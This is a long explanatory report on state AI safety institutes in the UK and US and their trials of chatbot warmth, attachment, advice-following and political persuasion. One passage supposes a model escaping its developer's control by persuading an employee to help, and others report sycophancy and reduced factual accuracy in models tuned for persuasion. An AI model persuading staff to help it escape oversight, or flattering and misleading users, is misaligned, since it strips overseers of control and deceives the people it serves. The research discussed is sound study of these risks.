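# What state safety institutes can study about AI model behaviour that commercial labs are unlikely to

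## State safety institutes and the questions companies have reason to avoid

A state safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that make them. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and the United States and Singapore soon followed. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connected these foundings with the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody can foresee its effects well, and by the time the effects are plain, people depend on the technology too much to change it easily. The three governments hoped to learn about the risks sooner by running tests themselves.

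Most of that testing concerns capability, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. A smaller body of work concerns model behaviour, meaning how a model acts towards its users: its tone, its honesty, how much it flatters them and how hard it pushes them to change their minds. Some questions about behaviour are uncomfortable for AI companies. If a friendly manner makes people attached to a chatbot without doing them any good, the company that sells it has little to gain from proving so. Whether a state institute is better placed to study such questions depends first on what its government set it up to do.

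### The British and American institutes

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The institute would test for capabilities that help people do harm, the security of the systems, loss of human control, and societal impacts, which explicitly included psychological effects, manipulation and persuasion. It would also concentrate on research that universities and companies were unable to do or were not doing. One possible project was to find new ways to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create. That subject is commercially delicate because an assistant that mostly tells people what suits them is pleasant to use.

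In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although the minister, Peter Kyle, said that its work would not change. The announcement did not mention psychological effects. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up that department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Narayan (2026) said the institute had over a hundred technical experts.

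The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the standards agency NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name matches President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "Super Intelligence", which *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes. Most of the body's published work carries the name CAISI.

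CAISI's mandate is narrower than the British institute's. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers, tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assessments of foreign systems, and protecting American technology from burdensome regulation abroad. The listed duty closest to studying a chatbot's effects on its user concerns "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' systems. The list does not cover an American-made persona that keeps Americans talking. CAISI is also meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The British institute is therefore much more likely to produce studies of how models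 treat their users.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries. Japan put its institute in a government technology agency, South Korea in a state electronics laboratory, Singapore at a university and Canada under its industry department. The European Union gave the work to its AI Office, which, unusually, also regulates general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

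### Regulators, universities and company safety teams

Unlike a regulator, AISI cannot order a company to do anything. The UK government wrote in 2023 that the institute would not decide on regulation, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for whether a company released a model. AISI has no legal power even to make a company hand over a model for testing, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and works by agreement with the developers. If it found that a model's persona harmed people, it could not require the company to alter the persona, and could only publish the evidence or take it to the company and to ministers.

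State institutes differ less sharply from universities. Academics study the same subject. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes a project that tracks people over several months to learn whether using chatbots changes how they see and value other people. Academics don't answer to a minister and can generally publish without asking one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has practical advantages. It offers recruits substantial funding and computing resources and "priority access to top models", sometimes before release, and it can draw on secret information that a university department will never see.

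A company's own safety team has the unreleased models, the records of how people use the released ones, and the means to change how a model behaves towards some users and observe how they respond. But it also works for the firm that sells the product. The UK government complained in 2023 that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results, and it proposed external tests "independent of commercial pressures". The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds that outside testers have no conflict of interest "in choosing which risks to evaluate for". A company team may report every result honestly and still never be given time to study whether the company's most popular feature is bad for people.

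### How user ratings shape a persona

A persona is the consistent character and manner that a model presents to users. It comes mostly from post-training, the later stage of a model's training. In the first stage the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous stock of text, and comes out able to write in almost any voice. Post-training narrows the range. One common method relies on people's ratings:

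1. The company shows people two answers to the same message and asks which they prefer, or it collects the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users click in the product.
2. It trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so that equal scores mean a coin flip.
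3. It adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started.
4. It gathers fresh ratings on the adjusted chatbot and goes round again.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a settled trait of the chatbot, so a chatbot can become flattering without anyone intending it. If raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100, the formula gives the warmer answer a score about 0.2 higher. The third step then pushes the chatbot towards warmth wherever that difference appears, and only the penalty limits the push.

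People also rate an answer seconds after it appears, so the score can't reflect whether the advice turned out badly a month later. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a December 2025 talk about her team's work at AISI, Gausen said that training on short-term preferences may select features that look beneficial at first but harm people's well-being over time. She drew this implication from a month-long trial of attachment to chatbots. The researchers set the chatbots' personas and measured how people responded, so the trial is more direct evidence about the harm than about whether ratings produce such personas.

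Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues point out in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that an AI can change a user's preferences over a long relationship. Later ratings would then partly reflect what earlier versions of the chatbot had taught people to like, so waiting a few months before asking for a rating would not fully solve the problem. Iason Gabriel worked at Google DeepMind when the paper appeared, so people inside the companies have thought about this too. Companies can resist the pull toward flattery by telling their raters to mark it down, and many also train models to follow written principles, with another model as the grader.

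Like ratings, revenue puts pressure on the persona, and it does so through engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Daily users are more likely to renew a subscription, or to reach the limits of the free version and start paying. They also see more advertising where the product carries it, their conversations may help train the next model, and they add to the user count that investors look at. More engagement doesn't always mean more profit, because every answer uses computing power, and a very heavy user on a flat monthly fee may cost the company more than she pays. The company mainly needs users to return, more than it needs each visit to be long.

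### Findings with awkward commercial implications

A finding is commercially awkward if its obvious remedy would reduce a company's revenue, reputation or product use, regardless of how serious the harm is. Learning that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent is far more alarming than learning that it is ingratiating. But the remedy for the first is to block a kind of request that almost no customer makes, whereas making the model less ingratiating means changing the product for everybody.

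Suppose a company with 100 million weekly users tests a cooler chatbot persona, one that claims no feelings and does not coax people to stay, and finds that the change would drive away 2 percent of users, or 2 million people. If 5 percent of users pay 20 dollars a month, and those who leave are as likely to pay as the rest, the company would lose 100,000 subscriptions, worth 24 million dollars a year. The remaining 98 million users might be a little better off, seeing friends somewhat more and relying on the chatbot somewhat less, but this benefit would not appear in the company's accounts. The company could also detect the lost users within weeks through an ordinary product test, but it would have to question the same people for months to detect a gain in well-being.

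The study itself carries a risk for the company, separate from the risks of any remedy. A company that has never measured attachment can truthfully say it knows of no problem. Once it has written results, a court or regulator may ask to see them.

A scandal or a lost lawsuit, however, might cost more than 24 million dollars, which gives a prudent company a reason to find the problem before anyone else does. Firms that sell mainly to offices may lose nothing by giving their models a reserved persona, and a firm that sells itself on trust could use the finding to advertise against its rivals. Because the same result may hurt some companies and help others, we can't predict from incentives alone what any particular company will do.

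### Three senses of "unlikely to study"

The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, which sets out its work on AI in everyday use, says that government has a unique role in "studying questions and developing mitigations that may not otherwise happen". It does not explain why the studies might not happen. A company may be unable to run a study, may prefer not to, or may run it and keep the result to itself, and each possibility calls for different evidence.

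Companies have both models and users, so if they are unable to study a question, there must be another reason. In 2023 the UK government pointed to two obstacles: tests that touch on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, and competition law and trade secrets limit what firms can tell one another. Those limits on sharing would hinder a side-by-side test of several rivals' unreleased models. An institute study that relies on access or knowledge no single company has would be evidence that companies are unable to do the same work. If even one company publishes an equivalent study, that would refute the claim of inability for that question.

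The best evidence that a company prefers not to study a question would be internal, such as a proposal that managers turned down for commercial reasons, or testimony from people who made such a proposal. Weaker evidence would be a pattern across companies, if they published a great deal about weapons and hacking and very little about attachment, although they had the means to study both. Such a gap could have innocent explanations. Month-long studies of people are slow and expensive, experiments on a company's own customers raise ethical and legal difficulties, and the researchers AI companies hire may find other problems more interesting.

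A study that a company ran but withheld leaves different traces. Documents may surface through a lawsuit, a former employee, or a regulator with the power to demand records. Sometimes a company reveals that a study exists by citing unreleased measurements to explain a product change. Without such evidence, outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a study or never ran one.

The best policy depends on why companies have not published the research. If they cannot do it, a state body will have to. If they can but would rather not, outside funding or public pressure might be enough to get it done. If they already have the results, requiring them to disclose those results would be quicker and cheaper than running a new trial.

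### Why AISI studies influence on people

AISI had reasons to take up this work that do not depend on what companies avoid. Gausen, who defines influence as an AI system getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not, gave two reasons for studying it. The first is urgency, because cases of suicide, fraud and belief in conspiracy theories involving chatbots have already been reported, while understanding of cause and effect remains, in her word, "immature". The second is that influence is a step in dangers that look purely technical. A model that tried to escape its developer's control might find it easier to persuade an employee to help than to defeat the security software. By that argument, persuasion is as much a part of a security institute's remit as hacking.

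The AI Security Institute made emotional dependence one of four priorities for its team on risks in everyday use, alongside overreliance on AI in critical services, fraud, and instability in financial markets. It identified young and vulnerable people as most at risk from companion chatbots. The research continued after the institute changed its name and turned to security. Under the heading "Human Influence", the institute lists a September 2024 study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, followed by work on chatbots and voters in September 2025 and on persuasion in December 2025.

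A model's influence on people is harder to measure than its skill at hacking. Gausen described five ways to measure it, in rising order of effort. The first four are to check whether the model refuses requests to manipulate someone, let it converse with a simulated user, have experts try to provoke it, and analyse records of real conversations. The first three show what a model will write but not how the writing affects a person, which depends on who the person is, what they believed beforehand and how long the exchange has lasted. Records of real conversations come closer to showing this, but companies hold them. Even with the records, a researcher who found that users of warm chatbots were lonelier could not tell whether the chatbots had made them lonely or lonely people had sought out warm chatbots.

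The fifth way, a randomised controlled trial, removes that doubt by assigning people to conditions by chance, for instance a warm persona or a cool one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including loneliness, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the persona. Gausen called such trials the "gold standard" for this purpose, and by the end of 2025 her team had run them with nearly 100,000 participants. Researchers who have a model whose manner they can alter themselves can run such a trial without customer records or a company's permission to test its commercial product. However, the conditions differ somewhat from ordinary life, because participants have signed up for a study and talk to the chatbot on the researchers' schedule.

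## Randomised trials of companionship and personal advice

Between April and June 2025, researchers from the University of Oxford and AISI ran the month-long trial behind Gausen's warning. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines how talking to a relationship-seeking AI every weekday affects people. In the paper, a relationship-seeking AI is a model that invites people to treat it as a social partner, for example by joking, claiming feelings or telling them about itself.

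They borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two normally go together, but a long-time smoker may get little pleasure from a cigarette and still find it hard to go an hour without one. If the same thing happens with chatbots, people's continued use of one is poor evidence that it does them good.

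Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate how likeable and how engaging the chatbot had been, on scales from 0 to 100. They measured wanting mainly through separation distress, by asking participants each week how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

### How the researchers built five versions of one chatbot

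The trial needed chatbots that differed in warmth and as little as possible in anything else. Kirk and colleagues made them from a single model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with a technique called a steering vector. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer before it predicts the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one of the layers. With the right vector, everything the model writes shifts in one direction, although its stored parameters stay as they were. The procedure had four steps:

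1. Three language models wrote thousands of imagined exchanges, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. After filtering out the poor ones and splitting longer conversations at each turn, the researchers had 15,896 examples for training and 245 for testing.
2. They searched for a vector, *v*, that made Llama more likely to give the warm reply when they added it and more likely to give the cool reply when they subtracted it.
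3. They trained 32 candidate vectors on two sizes of Llama and at various layers, then chose the one that best combined a strong effect on manner with little loss of coherence. It acts at layer 31 of the larger model.
4. During each conversation they added λ × *v* at that layer. At λ = +1 the model gets one full copy of the vector, at +0.5 half a copy, and at −1 it has one copy taken away. At λ = 0 it behaves as Meta released it.

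The search in the second step uses the reward model's S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). *W* is the logarithm of the factor by which adding *v* changes the probability of the warm reply, and *C* is the same quantity for the cool reply. If the vector doubles the first probability and halves the second, *W* − *C* is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Training adjusts *v* to minimise −log σ(0.1 × (*W* − *C*)), which raises the probability of the warm reply relative to the cool one. Half the time, training subtracts the vector and swaps *W* and *C*, so that subtracting *v* favours the cool reply.

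Kirk and colleagues also tried making GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet friendlier with written instructions, which are simpler than steering but gave them less control over the dose. One unit of steering raised a relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the equivalent change in the instructions raised it by 1.83 points in Claude and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Users could also override the instructions more easily. When a simulated user asked halfway through for a different style, such as "act more like a tool", the instructed models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while Llama under strong steering (λ = ±1.5) shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

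The unsteered Llama gave way about as easily as the instructed models. The trial's main comparisons are therefore between the two warm versions (λ = 0.5 and 1) and the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1), leaving out the middle version. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers had to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated and ranked the steered model's replies. They perceived more warmth as λ rose, with no significant loss of coherence. The average score on tests of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy) also rose, from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of λ, but its warmer versions were very probably also more agreeable. Its design therefore cannot separate people's response to friendliness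 from their response to agreement.

### Four weeks of conversations

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the study. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and earned £12 an hour plus a bonus for each week they completed.

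The trial randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot, a subject and a memory setting. About 400 people used each version. Half the participants discussed their health, work or relationships, and the other half debated UK policy proposals with a chatbot that argued in favour. Separately, half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the other half had one that started each day with no record of them. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

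The table shows the average differences, in points on scales from 0 to 100, that Kirk and colleagues found among the people who talked to the chatbot for a month.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cool | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling that the AI understands | +10.3 | +3.5 |
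| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, a change that the averages don't show. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cool versions more. Ratings of helpfulness stayed level throughout, so people apparently tired of the warmth without changing their minds about how useful the chatbot was.

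Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm versions of the chatbot. It rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. But participants' sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the warmer versions.

The rise in distress came mainly from the fourth week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In the first three weeks, participants who said they were sad that the week's conversations were over knew they would have another on Monday. Some of the apparent growth in wanting may therefore reflect a change in what the question meant. That can't explain the gap between the warm and cool versions, because everybody lost access on the same schedule.

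Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. They were lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1, where the chatbot gushed or claimed human experiences it could not have had. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The researchers also scored 100 commercial models and put the median 2025 release at about λ = 0.28, already near the peak.

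Giving the chatbots memory had no effect on how much participants liked them. Participants did notice it, and rated the chatbots with memory 83.6 out of 100 for seeming to remember, against 33.0 for those without. Even without memory, warm chatbots scored 13 points higher for personalisation than cool ones.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down. Participants could finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent stayed. Those who stayed had reported much more separation distress than those who left (65.6 points against 35.9). This behaviour is a useful check on the questionnaires, but it supports only some of the findings. Warm and cool versions did not differ significantly on average, because the coldest chatbot also drew many goodbyes. Nearly 16 percent of the people who said goodbye to that chatbot felt worse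 about it afterwards, about five times the share for any other version. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, but participants had not been randomly assigned between the two studies.

### The number needed to harm

An average can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also fitted separate trend lines to each person's liking and wanting of the chatbot. Both rose in 45.2 percent of participants and fell in 18.1 percent. Another 13.8 percent liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23.0 percent wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers called a dependency profile.

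The warm versions raised the odds of that profile by a factor of 1.28. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio does not translate directly into a number of people. If, for illustration, 21 percent of people with a cool chatbot show the profile, their odds are 0.21 / 0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, which is a probability of 0.340 / 1.340, or 25.4 percent. The increase is 4.4 percentage points, so one more person would develop the profile for about every 23 people (1 / 0.044) given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm.

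Emotional topics had the same effect as a warm persona, with one extra person affected for every 23 exposed. Discussing emotional topics with a warm chatbot is closest to what companion apps sell. Compared with debating policy with a cool chatbot, it had an odds ratio of 1.70, and the number needed to harm fell to 11.

"Harm" is a strong word for what the researchers counted, because they classified people by the direction of the two lines. A person whose enjoyment fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly is grouped with someone who is miserable without the chatbot. The statistical evidence for the first result is also thin. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual borderline. The result for the combination is firmer, with a p-value of 0.002.

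### No measurable gain in wellbeing

Attachment would be less objectionable if it came with better mental health. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

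These narrow intervals make the result more informative than most null results. The interval for emotional health excludes any benefit or harm larger than 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The warm versions lifted people's mood in the moment by 2.5 points more than the cool ones, but that advantage faded over the month.

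Discussing personal matters with the chatbot did not improve people's emotional health. After four weeks, people who had done so had slightly worse emotional health than those who had debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the personal conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The personal group was level with them, while the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations higher. They conclude that emotional conversations may carry an opportunity cost, because people could have spent the time on something better for them.

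That conclusion is weaker than the rest. People who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session, and adjusting for their earlier scores removes only some of the difference. The paper also prints an interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for the 0.09 estimate. An ordinary regression would put the estimate in the middle of the interval, not near the bottom, so at least one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

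A month of talking to the warm versions made people 11 points more inclined to say that AI seems conscious, and 5 points more inclined to say that it really is conscious or can feel. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the second belief.

### How far the results apply outside the trial

Kirk and colleagues assigned the personas at random and registered their hypotheses in advance. Few people dropped out, and those who did were spread evenly across the versions. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the warm persona caused the differences between the groups. The differences were small, mostly between 2 and 10 points out of 100, and the trial did not address whether a 6-point rise in reported sadness would change anyone's life.

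Nearly all the measures rely on participants' self-reports. A general wish to please the researchers would affect the warm and cool groups equally, so it would not bias the comparison. But participants may also have wanted to be nice about a chatbot that had been nice to them, which could produce some of the reported attachment. The goodbye task should have guarded against this, so it is disappointing that the two groups' results did not differ on average.

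The conversations were also unlike most people's use of a companion. Participants were paid to talk for a few minutes, on subjects from a menu, to a 2024 model far smaller than the leading models of the time. They were a cross-section of the public, and only 5 percent had used an AI built for companionship in the previous year. Someone who seeks out a companion because she is lonely and talks to it for three hours a night might become far more attached to it, or get more comfort from it, than these participants did. A more capable model might also hold people's interest for longer, so that their liking for it would not fade. The trial is better evidence about how a friendly manner affects ordinary users of a general chatbot, which is where most people encounter it.

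### Whether to call it dependence

Gausen told her audience that "people actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less", but the trial measured how likely people said they were to seek it. Kirk and colleagues are more cautious in places, although they also use the word dependency. They point out that a larger dose of drugs or gambling usually makes dependence worse, whereas the strongest dose in their trial put people off. Severe addiction also means continuing despite damage to health or livelihood, and they found no such damage. They suggest that heavy chatbot use may cause harm by crowding out better things, as heavy phone use does. Their measure of social health does not support this idea so far, since people with the warm versions were no more isolated after a month than the others.

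According to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, there is no official clinical diagnosis for addiction to social chatbots, so researchers have adapted the criteria for gambling, gaming and internet use. They look for an activity that dominates a person's life (salience), a need for more of it to get the same effect (tolerance), and distress when it stops (withdrawal). Sadness at the end of a week's conversations resembles, at most, mild withdrawal.

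Much of the other research is weaker than the Oxford and AISI trial. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 empirical studies of dependence on conversational AI and related conditions, and rated the evidence from 16 of them as lower-leverage and from the other six as moderate. Yan did the selection and grading alone and does not present the review as reproducible. Yan also criticises researchers for using "reliance", "attachment" and "dependence" for different processes. Questionnaires can make dependence look very common. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76 percent showed light to moderate dependence, a figure that probably includes a good deal of ordinary use.

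Others think stronger language fits. In work summarised in the HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas argues that attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain human bonds, is already the right framework for AI companions. There is also evidence that committed users feel more than mild sadness. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, users reacted with grief, anger and a sense of loss. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens this reaction to withdrawal but accepts that it may not amount to a diagnosis.

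People also grieve for friends and pets without being considered ill. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes as a hypothesis to test that concern should begin when someone cannot adapt to changes in one particular AI relationship and this predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life. Kirk and colleagues could not have tested this, because the participants who talked to the chatbot for a month answered their last questions on the day they lost it. "Attachment" is a fair word for what the study found, but showing "dependence" would require evidence from the weeks afterwards.

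### Taking personal advice from a chatbot

In July 2025, AISI ran a separate trial on what people do with a chatbot's advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 UK adults talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular consumer models. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the researchers randomly assigned these participants to eight versions of the chatbot. The versions covered every combination of three features: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete steps, and whether it received the person's details and questionnaire answers. A control group chatted about a hobby instead. About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they felt.

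Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to people who talked about hobbies, and 59.5 percent of them said they had followed those. The 16-point difference is the better measure of what discussing a personal problem adds. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, and neither of the other two features made a reliable difference.

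People did not become noticeably warier as the stakes rose. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 percent still reported following the advice, a high rate even though it was the lowest for any level of severity. A second model graded the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, but that grade did not predict who followed it. Luettgau and colleagues infer that developers should build in protections because users can't be relied on to be cautious. The inference is sensible but rests on a correlation, because the study did not assign people to severe or minor problems.

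These findings rely on self-reports, and people can easily say they followed advice when they didn't. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that measured a decision instead. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and, after talking to an AI or another person, decided how much of any winnings to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed how they divided the money. People with a career problem may be more willing to follow advice, since they have usually come looking for it, but the result is still a reason to treat 75.6 percent as an upper estimate. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), few participants adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

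Luettgau and colleagues combined ten measures of mood, health and wellbeing into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so they may have felt better because they are the sort of people who act on suggestions. Between 6 and 8 percent of participants got noticeably worse on short tests for depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same in every group.

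Because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, the finding that discussing a problem did no more good than discussing a hobby doesn't show whether either conversation was better than none. Twenty minutes is also a short time. A single session with a human counsellor might well make no difference to people's answers on a wellbeing questionnaire three weeks later.

Longer programmes with AI designed for psychological support can do better. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 977 university students to 12 weeks of an AI-based psychological intervention, group therapy or a waiting list. The AI group gained more in wellbeing and life satisfaction than either of the other groups and was still ahead three months after the programme. The lack of benefit in AISI's two trials therefore applies to casual use of general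 chatbots and is weak evidence against AI therapy.

The advice was mostly harmless. Luettgau and colleagues ran every reply through a filter trained on experts' ratings and replaced any that it flagged. They checked the flagged replies by hand and found that 0.09 percent of all the chatbot's replies were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply.

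### The awkward result for a company

OpenAI could use that last figure in an advertisement. The finding about personal details is more sensitive for companies that promote memory and personalisation as improvements, because personal information made people more likely to follow the chatbot's advice. But a company could reasonably respond that people who received personalised advice also reported slightly higher wellbeing at follow-up than those who received impersonal advice.

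In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became most attached at the same level of friendliness that they found most engaging. The warm versions of the AI were no more helpful than the cool ones and left people no better off. On this evidence, a company that made its AI less warm would take nothing measurable away from users except some enjoyment, and that loss would shrink each week.

The company, however, would lose customers immediately after making the change. The cool versions were 11 points behind in the first session, when a new customer decides whether to come back. Participants in the trial had time to warm to a chatbot they didn't like at first, because they had agreed to return the next day and were paid to do so. Customers who find a chatbot dull can switch to a rival the next day. Instant ratings and product tests that lasted a few days would therefore favour the friendlier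 persona.

A patient company might find the same numbers somewhat encouraging, because the gap was only 4 points by the end of the month. It could also check the result on its own product. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a 28-day trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and MIT had already run with 981 people, so a study of this length and kind was feasible for a company.

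## Experiments on persuasion, political information and private facts

Half the participants in the month-long companionship trial debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued for it. AISI's largest experiment tested how far a chatbot can shift people's opinions in such a debate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues released the results in July 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and *Science* published them that December.

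### How the researchers measured a change of mind

The 76,977 participants were UK adults from an online panel. Each rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then discussed it by text with one of 19 AI models and rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. They used 707 issues, balanced between left-wing and right-wing positions.

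A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If people who had argued with a model finished at 58 on average and the control group at 49, the effect would be 9 points. This average does not show whether everyone changed their rating a little or a few people changed theirs a lot.

The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the statement. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they continued for seven exchanges, or about nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained in the GPT-4o group.

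### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training and instructions affected how persuasive AI models were more than model size or tailoring arguments to a person did. The last two are common fears about AI persuasion, and both had some effect. The table gives the average gain in persuasion from each change, in points, and its effect on the percentage of the model's factual claims that were accurate.

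| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the first stage of training | +1.6 | Higher, among models with identical post-training |
| Reward model for persuasion (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (GPT-4o of March 2025) |
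| Information about the user | +0.4 | – |

Persuasiveness rose steadily with size among models that the researchers had post-trained identically, but they found no reliable pattern among the companies' own models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 10.5, although GPT-4.5 probably took about five times as much computing power to train. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, but the difference in their persuasiveness was larger than the gain the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

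To study post-training directly, the researchers used a reward model, a tool companies use to make chatbots likeable. They trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far an answer would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama model they treated, which has 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop. The companies' models gained only about 0.6 points from the same treatment, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

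The researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The instruction to supply facts and evidence was the most effective, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from political psychology did worse than the bare instruction, including moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the other person's experiences and listening without judging).

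Surprisingly, personal data increased persuasion by less than one point, whichever method the researchers used. They gave models the participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also trained the models on details such as age, gender and party.

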